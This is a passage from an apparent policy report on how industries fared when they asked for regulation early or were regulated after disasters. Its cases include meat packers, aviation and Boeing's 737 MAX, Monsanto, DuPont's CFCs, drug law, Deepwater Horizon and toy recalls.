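Chemical makers have been less supportive of the EPA's accident rule. After an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety. The EPA tightened the rule in January 2017, shortly before he left office. An industry coalition including the American Chemistry Council was among those that petitioned against the changes. According to the EPA, most of the new requirements never took effect, and the agency rescinded or modified many of them in 2019. It restored much of the 2017 rule in 2024, under President Biden, and announced in March 2025, under President Trump, that it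 would reconsider that decision.

The EPA published its new proposal on 24 February 2026. It would rescind or sharply reduce many of the 2024 requirements, including some that the agency thinks duplicate OSHA's process-safety rule, and would limit what the public can find out, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). According to the federal regulatory agenda, published by the White House budget office (OMB), industry would save about $235 million to $242 million a year. In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

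Both the 2017 and 2024 versions of the accident rule made some plants study whether they could use safer technology, much as Corzine's bill would have done. Since 2002 the industry has fairly consistently accepted a duty to plan and to guard its plants, but resisted rules that let officials question its choice of chemicals and processes. The relief it has won from the accident rule came after changes of president, and there is no sign that Responsible Care contributed much.

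Nobody knows how much the disputed requirements would improve safety. Accidental releases that injured or killed people have risen by nearly 50 per cent in recent years, according to *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists. That figure alone doesn't show that a stricter rule would have prevented them. The EPA wants to remove burdens where it has no specific data showing that the standards reduce accidents. It could hardly have such data, since most of the 2017 requirements never took effect and plants had until 2027 to comply with many of the 2024 ones.

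## What did industries get when they asked for rules early?

Chemical makers came to support a federal security rule, but Congress later let it expire. Other industries asked for rules that lasted. American meat packers sought federal inspection to win back European buyers, aviation companies sought federal licensing to attract passengers and investors, and DuPont backed limits on CFCs when it could expect to sell the replacements. All three got much of what they wanted. Monsanto asked for federal oversight of genetically modified crops before it had any to sell. It got the oversight but still met fierce opposition in Europe.

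Only the aviation companies and Monsanto asked for rules before something had gone badly wrong in their own business. The packers asked after foreign governments shut out their pork, and they bargained over a second law in 1906 after a scandal. DuPont changed its position after scientists found a hole in the ozone layer. Nobody has compared these industries with similar ones that did not ask for rules, so the evidence on what the rules achieved is weaker than the evidence from share-price studies of chemical firms.

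### Meat: a government seal for foreign buyers

In the 1870s and 1880s three Chicago firms, Armour, Swift and Morris, grew large by slaughtering animals on a disassembly line and shipping the meat in refrigerated railway cars. Critics called them the Beef Trust. They sold a great deal abroad until Germany and other European countries banned American pork between 1879 and 1881, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from parasitic worms in undercooked pork. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, according to Newman's *Playing the Defense* (2024). Newman, an economist and a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, thinks the bans mainly protected European farmers, though he accepts that American pork carried both diseases.

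The packers at first feared that asking for inspection would look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds when they realised they could present it as an extra guarantee. In 1884 their lobbyist proposed a voluntary inspection system for exports, which the packers would pay for. Despite the packers' objections, Congress instead created the Bureau of Animal Industry, a veterinary agency to control animal disease. The bans stayed in place, and by 1889 exports had fallen to $59 million.

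A Senate proposal of 1890 would have made government vets inspect meat at the port and required salted pork to be kept in salt for sixty days. Armour sent a lobbyist, who persuaded Congress to allow inspection in Chicago and to require it for salted meat only where the importing country insisted. The packers were satisfied, but Germany objected that the law did not cover carcasses. In March 1891 Congress passed a stronger act. Inspectors would examine animals for export before and after slaughter, and packers could volunteer for inspection of meat they sold to other states.

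This time taxpayers paid for inspection. The packers got a government seal that, by Newman's account, let them charge an eighth to a quarter of a cent more for each product, and the Bureau spent most of its money on the larger plants. Exports recovered to $114 million by 1900 as several countries lifted their bans, but that was still below the 1881 figure. European governments were also under pressure from an 1890 tariff law that let the president tax sugar from countries that treated American goods unfairly. This threatened Germany, which exported a lot of sugar.

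The inspection seal brought the packers an unexpected cost. When inspectors condemned a diseased animal, its owner bore the loss, while smaller firms without inspectors could go on selling such meat. The packers tried to recover some of the money by secretly selling condemned meat domestically, until Congress penalised interstate trade in it in 1895.

Other groups besides the packers also wanted inspection. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces the 1891 act partly to farmers' and local slaughterhouses' fear of the packers' market power. Law (2024), in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, explains that western cattle raisers wanted inspectors to show that their animals were healthy, while eastern slaughterhouses wanted them to show that Chicago's refrigerated beef was unwholesome. The packers' lobbying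 is therefore only part of the reason the law passed.

### Did the big packers gain at the expense of small ones?

The 1891 act let inspectors certify that an animal was free of disease at slaughter but gave them no authority over the rooms where workers cured, pickled and smoked the meat. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filthy conditions in those rooms, and meat sales fell. Federal inspection gave the packers little protection because it had never covered the conditions that disgusted their customers.

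Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana proposed compulsory inspection and federal sanitary rules, and wanted the packers to pay for the inspectors. The big packers accepted inspection but did not want to pay for it. Thomas Wilson, their spokesman before a House committee, did not object to more inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". Their allies in the House rewrote the proposal so that taxpayers paid, and the final act more than tripled the inspection budget, to $3 million. A scandal had already made some law likely, so the packers were bargaining over its terms rather than accepting regulation early.

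According to Legal History Blog (2018), the packers welcomed the act because they expected it to restore their reputation and because its costs might drive out small competitors. Newman's figures suggest that many small competitors did suffer.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All slaughtering and packing firms | 1,367 (1889) | 1,080 (1899) |
| Packers selling between states | 923 (1906) | 300 (1910) |
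| Armour's profit as a share of its net worth | 6% (1906) | over 9% (1910) |
| Big Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter | 60% (1908) | 69% (1919) |
| Meat exports | $115 million (1906) | $68 million (1914) |

The rules hurt small firms in two ways after 1906. The Department of Agriculture could decide that a firm was too small to justify an inspector, and the firm then had to stop selling to other states. Firms that did get an inspector often had to rebuild. One packer complained in 1910 that the rules required separate machinery for jobs that a small plant did on one machine. The big firms already had modern plants, so the same rules cost them less.

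The fall from 923 to 300 probably exaggerates the damage, because a packer that stopped shipping across state lines could still sell within its own state. The large firms' share of inspected slaughter rose by only nine points in eleven years, partly because of wartime orders from Europe. If two-thirds of their interstate competitors disappeared, most of those firms must have been tiny. The evidence that large firms gained from the 1891 act is even weaker. The number of firms fell over the next decade, but inspection was optional and the big packers bore the cost of condemned animals. Large firms probably gained at the expense of small ones from the 1906 act, but it is unclear whether they did from the 1891 act.

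That does not settle whether the public lost. Newman thinks it did, and cites an industry estimate that the 1906 act added three to five cents a pound to the price of meat, about a quarter of the total. Law replies that inspection may still have improved the market by stopping the sale of diseased meat that shoppers could not recognise. He cites Olmstead and Rhode's estimates that the Bureau's campaign against Texas fever, a cattle disease, returned between 9 and 20 times its cost, and its campaign against foot and mouth disease up to 40 times. Those campaigns were separate from meat inspection in packing plants, so the estimates are weak evidence about the 1906 act itself, but they do show that the agency the packers had opposed in 1884 produced large benefits.

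The big packers' advantage lasted little more than a decade. In 1920 the government made them give up their stockyards and stay out of retailing, because ranchers and grocers were still complaining about their power. Refrigerated lorries then let smaller firms slaughter near the ranches, and by 1929 the Chicago packers' share had fallen to 58 per cent.

### Aviation: licences for a business that frightened customers

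In the early 1920s anyone in America could buy a surplus military aeroplane and sell rides in it without a federal licence or any inspection. The manufacturers' trade body, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, counted 1,200 civilian aeroplanes in 1922 and said that established companies operated half of them. According to TIME's *Dangerous Gypsies*, those companies had 12 accidents that injured seven people, while travelling "gypsy" pilots had 122 that injured 100. If the travelling pilots flew the other half of the fleet, they had about 20 accidents per 100 aeroplanes, compared with two for the companies.

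The comparison is rough, because the Chamber was counting its members' competitors and did not adjust for how much each group flew. But it explains why the companies wanted a law. Passengers could not tell a careful operator from a careless one, so every crash could put them off flying with anyone. The Chamber asked Congress to act.

Besides its reputation problem, the airline business had no liability insurance, inadequate aircraft and almost no airports or marked routes, according to Downs in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. Manufacturers distrusted one another, and politicians still suspected an "aviation trust" because aircraft production had gone badly in the First World War. Several bills failed before the 1926 act. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government", which Downs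 considers not quite accurate.

Two events in 1925 ended the delay. Congress agreed to pay private companies to carry airmail, which brought in investors with money at stake. Then the navy's airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell accused the government of criminal neglect of aviation. President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses and reported in little more than a month. It recommended that the federal government inspect aircraft, license pilots and provide navigation aids, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*. The companies had asked for a law before any major airline disaster, but the *Shenandoah* crash helped them get it.

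The *Air Commerce Act*, which Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926, gave the Secretary of Commerce a duty "to foster air commerce" as well as regulate it. The Commerce Department licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated accidents. It also built and ran lights and radio beacons at public expense, and by early 1929 lights marked the whole route across the continent. The first regulations, at the end of 1926, came out of conferences with pilots, operators and manufacturers. Existing operators could keep flying until July 1927 while officials considered their applications, and the penalty for not applying was $500, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's history *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. For an established company this was a modest rule, and it came with a large public subsidy.

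American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and around 400,000 in 1930. The act probably helped, but so did the mail payments, better aeroplanes and the enthusiasm that followed Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927. The act's effect on safety is harder to judge because there are no reliable figures from before it. TIME reported in 1938 that deaths in American commercial aviation averaged 33 a year from 1928 to 1935, then jumped to 67 in 1936 and 66 in 1937. People were flying several times as many miles by then, so the risk on each journey had probably fallen. In 1939 scheduled airlines had only nine passenger deaths, although travel had risen by an estimated 40 per cent in a year, according to TIME's *Safety Upstairs*. They flew about 733 million passenger-miles that year, so there were roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million.

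The licensing rules covered only aircraft flying between states or abroad, so a travelling pilot who stayed inside one state could avoid them until that state passed its own law. Established companies gained more clearly from their closeness to government. William MacCracken, the Chicago lawyer who had helped draft the act, became the first head of the new agency. After leaving it, he chaired meetings in 1930 at which the Postmaster General divided mail routes among the large airlines. Smaller operators complained that they could not match the large airlines' bids, the Senate investigated, and the government cancelled all the mail contracts in February 1934. The same small group of officials and companies was involved in both the safety law and this scandal, though the law did not cause the scandal.

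### Later crashes and the 737 MAX

Airlines still faced new laws after the 1926 act. A crash in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting, and a Senate committee blamed the government's navigation aids, which the same department both ran and investigated. In 1938 Congress moved aviation to an independent authority. The airlines benefited from this too, because the authority also controlled routes and fares and admitted no new major airline for the next forty years.

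In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Kennedy, writing for History.com, describes how public outcry led Congress to pass the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the FAA. Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but the government had done little to reduce the risk of collisions. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission attributes crashes in this period partly to military and civilian controllers running separate systems in the same airspace. The FAA took over both systems.

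Each of these laws reorganised and strengthened the regulator, and none restricted how much people could fly. Already having a regulator may have helped the airlines, because after a crash Congress could blame the agency and reform it instead of asking whether commercial flying should continue. This is conjecture, but if it is right, the airlines benefited from the early rule even though it did not make later rules lighter.

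The weakness in this arrangement was the regulator's closeness to the companies. Congress did not remove the FAA's duty to promote aviation until 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. The agency also relied on manufacturers' employees to certify much of the companies' work on its behalf, partly because it could not match the industry's salaries or expertise. In October 2018 Congress passed a law that Boeing had lobbied for, which made it harder for the FAA to take back that certification work.

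A few weeks later a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not told pilots about the software before the first crash. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing had certified 96 per cent of the aeroplane's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the employees who did this work on the FAA's behalf felt undue pressure from managers, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

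Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA was among the last. American airlines could not fly it again for about 20 months. In 2019 Boeing made its first annual loss since 1997, and by January 2020 it expected the crisis to cost it more than $18 billion. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

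Boeing had saved time and money by doing its own certification, but the saving was small compared with these losses. The accident did not hurt its main competitor, Airbus, which won orders while the MAX was grounded because airlines and passengers knew which aeroplane had crashed and who had made it. In the chemical industry of the late 1980s, by contrast, one firm's accident cost other firms about as much as it cost its own shareholders. When the public can recognise a company's product, the company has more to lose from its own mistakes and less from its competitors'.

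### Gene technology: rules that scientists and Monsanto asked for

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, publicly asked colleagues to stop the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume them.

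They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the guidelines banned some experiments. The NIH could withdraw funding from a university that disobeyed. Private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

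Asilomar began as self-regulation, before any known accident, and was followed a year later by guidelines that bound only some laboratories. It helped forestall federal legislation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976, and Congress considered more than a dozen bills over the next two years, but none became law. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, so the guidelines were not the only reason they failed.

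The scientists also got lighter rules later, when the NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments, because years of work had produced no sign of the feared infections, not to reward scientists for their restraint. But an agency could change its guidelines in months, while a law passed in 1977 might have kept its strictest provisions for decades. Critics complain that the scientists kept this freedom by discussing only laboratory accidents at Asilomar and leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering living things.

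In June 1986 the White House divided oversight of gene technology among three existing agencies: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EPA and the Department of Agriculture. Late that year four executives from Monsanto, an American chemical company that was moving into seeds, visited Vice President George Bush to ask for regulation of genetically modified crops that were not yet on the market. They thought people would be more willing to eat modified food if the government had checked it.

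Monsanto later became less patient, and the rules became milder. In 1992 the FDA decided to treat most genetically modified foods like any others. Companies did not have to label them, and consulting the agency before selling them was voluntary. Monsanto began selling modified soya beans in 1996, and by 2000 American farmers were planting them on more than half of their soya fields. Judged by American sales, accepting regulation early had worked for the company.

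European governments also adopted rules early, but the outcome was different. A European law of 1990 required approval for modified crops, and officials approved Monsanto's soya in April 1996. A month earlier, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Then American soya arrived with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not avoid the modified ones. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own products, and European governments approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. American farm groups estimated the lost maize exports at around $300 million a year. In 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, admitted to a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably antagonised more people than it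 had persuaded.

The modified soya was regulated, but Europeans had just seen officials fail and rejected their judgement on a food that offered shoppers nothing in return. It saved farmers work when they sprayed weeds, but it was no cheaper or tastier. An American regulator could do nothing about the distrust or the lack of benefit to shoppers. Stricter American rules might have helped with labelling, since separating the beans would have given European shoppers a choice, though it would also have raised costs for farmers and grain merchants.

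Weak checks also caused trouble in the United States. In 2000 an environmental group found StarLink, a modified maize made by Monsanto's competitor Aventis, in taco shells. The EPA had approved it only as animal feed, because it might cause allergies, and relied on farmers and grain merchants to keep it out of food. Nobody confirmed an allergic reaction, but food companies recalled hundreds of products, and buyers in Japan and South Korea cut their orders of American maize, whichever company had supplied the seed.

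### Refrigerants: DuPont and the end of CFCs

Two chemists at the University of California warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health, then spent a decade arguing that the evidence was not good enough. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays. Two years later DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade group that opposed further American limits.

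DuPont also slowed its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. It knew of gases that could work, but they would cost several times as much, and without a law no manufacturer would pay that for a refrigerator that cooled no better.

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Environmental lawyers had also sued to make the EPA regulate CFCs, so American producers risked limits that their European competitors would escape. In September 1986 the Alliance and DuPont announced support for an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a demand for them. A treaty would bind DuPont's foreign competitors, which a national law would not. The company's new position was not simply a response to science, since researchers did not establish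 that chlorine from CFCs caused the Antarctic hole until 1987.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont still resisted a complete ban. In early March 1988 its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut. Within three weeks an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty's members agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

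DuPont could bear the cost more easily than a smaller producer because CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its sales and it had the research laboratories to develop replacements. Other producers also gained. The EPA implemented the treaty by dividing a shrinking production quota among existing producers. Prices would rise far more than production costs, since millions of refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed the gases. The agency expected producers to make billions of dollars in windfall profits, but in 1989 Congress taxed the gases, which took much of this money.

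The ozone layer is slowly recovering. The main replacements for CFCs, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not harm it, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the pattern repeated. By the 2010s DuPont and its competitor Honeywell had developed and patented a newer generation of refrigerants. Both supported limits on HFCs, and in December 2020 Congress passed a phase-down with the backing of the same trade group. Companies without the new patents complained about the price of the new refrigerants.

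### Customers, trust and cost

The successful rules gave buyers a reason to buy. A German importer or a nervous passenger could not judge a product's safety, but an inspector's seal or a federal licence offered some assurance. Refrigerator manufacturers needed to know that their competitors would also have to switch to a more expensive gas. Federal oversight of Monsanto did less to reassure shoppers, because the food carried no label and the crop gave them no benefit that might have outweighed their doubts.

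Buyers also had to trust the regulator. American meat inspectors worked for the government, not for Armour, and they condemned enough animals to annoy the packers. The packers lost money on those animals, but a seal that never cost them anything would have been worth little to foreign governments. The FAA's reputation rested on decades of falling accident rates, and it suffered badly when investigators learned how much of the 737 MAX Boeing itself had certified. European officials had lost public trust over BSE before Monsanto's soya arrived. A company that asks for a rule therefore benefits from an inspector who can refuse its products, though in any given year a lenient inspector will usually cost it less.

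Supporters could also afford the rules, often because someone else paid. Taxpayers financed the meat inspectors and the airway beacons, buyers of refrigerators paid more for the substitutes, and small packers bore costs that large ones had already met. These cases are therefore less encouraging for an industry that would have to pay for its own oversight. The packers fought the Beveridge bill when it proposed charging them for inspection.

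These three conditions come from a few cases that historians remember partly because the industry's request was unusual. An industry that asked for a rule, got it and gained nothing would probably have left fewer records, so these cases cannot show how often industries gain by accepting rules early.

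## What happened to industries that were regulated after a disaster?

Industries that waited for a disaster ended up with rules that varied in strictness. American drug makers came under demanding laws in 1938 and 1962, and the large companies prospered under them. Oil companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico faced a ban of less than five months after the 2010 blowout, then safety rules that successive presidents tightened and loosened. Toy makers got a strict law about a year after the lead-paint recalls of 2007, and it was hardest on small firms that had recalled nothing. The cost to the companies at fault also varied widely. The firm behind the drug deaths of 1937 paid a fine of about $26,000, while the blowout cost BP about $65 billion.

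### How often does a disaster bring strict rules?

Scholars often say that new regulation follows crises. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, called this a "commonplace assertion" that almost nobody had examined. A proper test would need a list of disasters that included those that led to no new regulation, and nobody seems to have compiled one for industrial accidents.

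*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, does not supply one either. Balleisen and colleagues wanted to know how governments respond to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, so they mostly chose cases in which some change followed. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have brought no significant regulation. Congress created a programme against acid rain in 1990 without a crisis to prompt it.

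In *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), the economist Matthew Kahn studied how members of the House of Representatives voted on 380 environmental bills between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen of the bills came directly after one of five disasters: the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reactor accidents, Bhopal, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The average member was less likely to take the environmental side on those 15 bills than on other bills in the same year. Kahn attributes this to environmentalists proposing more ambitious laws after disasters, which puts moderates off.

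None of the five disasters reduced regulation, but Kahn thinks only Love Canal expanded it greatly, because it led to the Superfund programme for cleaning up waste sites. He argues that regulation grows least where there are few polluters, or where fines and public disapproval can already change their behaviour. Five disasters are too few to test that idea, and people can disagree about how to classify them. For example, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, treat the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a clear case of a disaster changing policy, because it ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

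The largest count, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), covers 85 countries taking part in an international plan to reduce disaster risk. Governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, and the researchers compared each country's average score for 2007–11 with its average for 2011–15. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress. But those that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual in the earlier period improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. For example, storms and floods killed 21 people in Australia, well above its long-term average, and 15 in Canada, well below its own, but neither country's score changed much.

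This is weak evidence about industry, because no company is to blame for a flood and governments may rate themselves too generously. But it does include the disasters that led to no change.

Many disasters change little, partly because a single event seldom creates an opening for reform, according to DeLeo and colleagues. Officials more often act after several events have exposed the same problem, and only while the public is still paying attention. Even a new law may just put more money into existing programmes. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, adds that significant change is more likely when the harm is severe, when there are obvious villains and victims, and when people think it could happen to them. It also helps if the government has already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked, as was the case both times with American drug law.

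### Medicines: two bills that were already waiting

By 1937 almost everyone agreed that the American food and drug law of 1906 was obsolete. Legislators had settled most of their disputes about its replacement, but the bill had stalled, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). That year the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its safety, because no law required safety tests.

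Massengill made 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find it, and they recovered all but about six gallons, which killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling a poisonous medicine was legal, so the agency could seize the drug only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The company's owner denied any responsibility, and the firm stayed in business for decades.

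The deaths revived the bill and led to a new requirement being added to it. From 1938, a manufacturer had to send the FDA evidence that a new medicine was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the medicine.

By 1962 another bill, which grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's investigation of high drug prices, was in trouble. A Senate committee had removed the patent limits that drug makers feared most. Then Americans learned about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. But its American distributor had already sent out more than 2.5 million tablets for "experimental" use. About 20,000 patients took them, including 624 reported as pregnant, and ten women who took them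 early in pregnancy had babies with deformities, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*.

Congress passed Kefauver's bill that October. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they needed the FDA's permission before testing it on people. A new drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency didn't respond to the application.

*Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) objects that these rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. The drug did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had stopped it under the 1938 safety rule. Hooper and Henderson say myths about the episode led the FDA to obstruct useful drugs for decades. Their objection is good against the requirement to prove that drugs work, but weaker against the controls on testing, because the mothers of all ten of those American babies took the drug as an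 experiment.

Companies introduced far fewer new drugs after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* counted new chemical entities, compounds that nobody had sold as medicines before.

| Period | New chemical entities introduced in the United States | Their share of prescription-drug sales at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | 20.0% |
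| 1962–66 | 93 | 8.6% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 5.5% |

In 1973 Sam Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the 1962 law. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs followed demand for medicines. He then projected that relationship forward and treated the gap between the projection and the actual number as the effect of the law. He estimated the law's benefit in a similar way. If doctors had been wasting money on useless new drugs before 1962, demand for each drug should have fallen as they found out. It fell little, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. Overall he put the yearly effect on consumers at roughly

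$100 million saved on ineffective drugs − $300–400 million lost from fewer new drugs and less information − $50 million lost from weaker competition = a net loss of $250–350 million

The FDA replied at Senate hearings that the number of important new drugs had held steady and that Americans lacked no useful medicine available abroad. Seidman points out that this was close to a tautology, because the agency recognised a drug as safe and effective only if the evidence met its own standard. The agency also said it could not put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs, but still asserted that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

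Grabowski and colleagues found a more serious weakness in Peltzman's method, which attributes the effects of every other change after 1962 to the law. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious, and scientists were developing more expensive safety tests that companies might have adopted without a law. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same changes but did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1971. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. By this comparison, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and other causes tripled it. The true effect of regulation may be larger, because Britain also tightened its rules somewhat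 in 1963 and British companies developed drugs with the American market in mind.

The FDA's caution did delay new drugs. The pharmacologist William Wardell listed drugs that British patients could get and Americans could not, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution. The FDA approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, and some of its staff blamed one official who thought there were enough already. The agency then sped up its reviews, and in 1974 the head of its drugs bureau retracted its earlier claim about medicines abroad. But caution also had benefits. Practolol, one of the British drugs that critics said Americans were missing, turned out to damage some patients' eyes and intestines, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

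Peltzman probably also underestimated how many useless medicines were on sale. The 1962 law made the FDA re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman had concluded from experts' ratings that fewer than 10 per cent of new chemical entities were ineffective. Both figures may be right, since many of the rejected products were combinations or copies of older drugs, but patients were paying for those too.

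Established companies gained because trials were expensive, which discouraged newcomers. The $50 million in Peltzman's sum is his estimate of what this cost consumers. *Peltzman Revisited* found a similar effect much later. After the United States eased approval for generic drugs from 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell.

Approval also made companies' promises easier to believe. Doctors cannot test medicines themselves and, as Seidman explains, have few ways to check what a manufacturer tells them. A company with an approved drug can point to controlled trials that a sceptical agency has examined. None of the estimates measure the value of this credibility, so it is unclear whether it repaid the cost of the trials. Drug makers have at least been willing to pay for the credibility. In 1992 they agreed to fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and Congress has renewed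 the fees every five years since.

### Offshore oil: a large bill and movable rules

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and set fire to the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The offshore oil industry had rejected a modest rule before the disaster. In the early 1990s the US government considered requiring offshore operators to run formal safety-management programmes. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote a voluntary standard instead, which held off a compulsory one for about 17 years. In 2009 regulators proposed to make parts of the standard compulsory, and BP told them that the voluntary programmes had been very successful. BP's Macondo well blew out seven months later, and in October 2010 the government made the whole standard compulsory.

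In late May 2010 the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling, which idled 33 rigs, most of them working for companies that had nothing to do with the accident. A federal judge blocked the order in June, the department issued a new one in July, and it lifted the ban in October. Government economists estimated that the ban temporarily reduced Gulf Coast employment by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The department didn't issue the first new permit for the kind of deepwater drilling it had banned until the end of February 2011. Companies also lost the chance to drill in new areas. President Obama had proposed opening parts of the Atlantic and the eastern Gulf three weeks before the blowout, but he withdrew the proposal in December 2010.

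BP's shares lost half their value in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon accident. By 2018 the company put its total cost at about $65 billion, more than a third of its market value on the day of the accident. The money went mainly to the clean-up, compensation and penalties, including a settlement of about $20 billion with the federal government and five states, and very little went to complying with new rules.

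If most of a company's losses after a disaster are payments for damage, as BP's bill suggests, accepting a rule early helps little unless the rule prevents the accident. It is uncertain whether the 2009 proposal would have prevented BP's accident, because BP already had its own safety-management system. BP's competitors lost months of drilling over an accident they had not caused. That summer, four of them, including ExxonMobil and Shell, committed $1 billion to equipment for containing a future blowout.

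Balleisen asked in 2014 whether the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster had brought only "limited/cosmetic change". Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. The House voted to remove the $75 million cap on a company's liability for economic damage from a spill, but the Senate did not act, and BP paid more only because it waived the cap. The Interior Department did more. It broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and enforced safety rules, and in 2016 it issued stricter rules for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well that is out of control.

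The Trump administration relaxed parts of those rules in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023. In February 2025 Trump's new Interior Secretary ordered a review of the 2023 version. A July 2025 law requires 30 sales of drilling rights in the Gulf by 2040, and the administration's draft plan for 2026 to 2031 would also offer waters off California. Oil production in the federal Gulf fell by about a fifth between 2010 and 2013, partly because of the ban, but reached a record in 2019. Within a decade, most of the industry had outlasted the regulatory backlash, but BP was still paying its settlement.

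### Toys: a law that small makers could not afford

In August 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy maker, recalled about 1.5 million toys because a Chinese contractor had used lead paint. Later recalls included about 18 million toys with small magnets that children could swallow, a fault in Mattel's own designs. The United States had banned lead paint on toys in 1978, so the lead paint got through because of inadequate checking.

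The economists Freedman, Kearney and Lederman found that even manufacturers with no toy recalls in 2007 sold about a quarter fewer toys for infants and small children that Christmas than in earlier years. The industry's trade association had asked for compulsory testing in September, but by then the recalls had already made a law likely.

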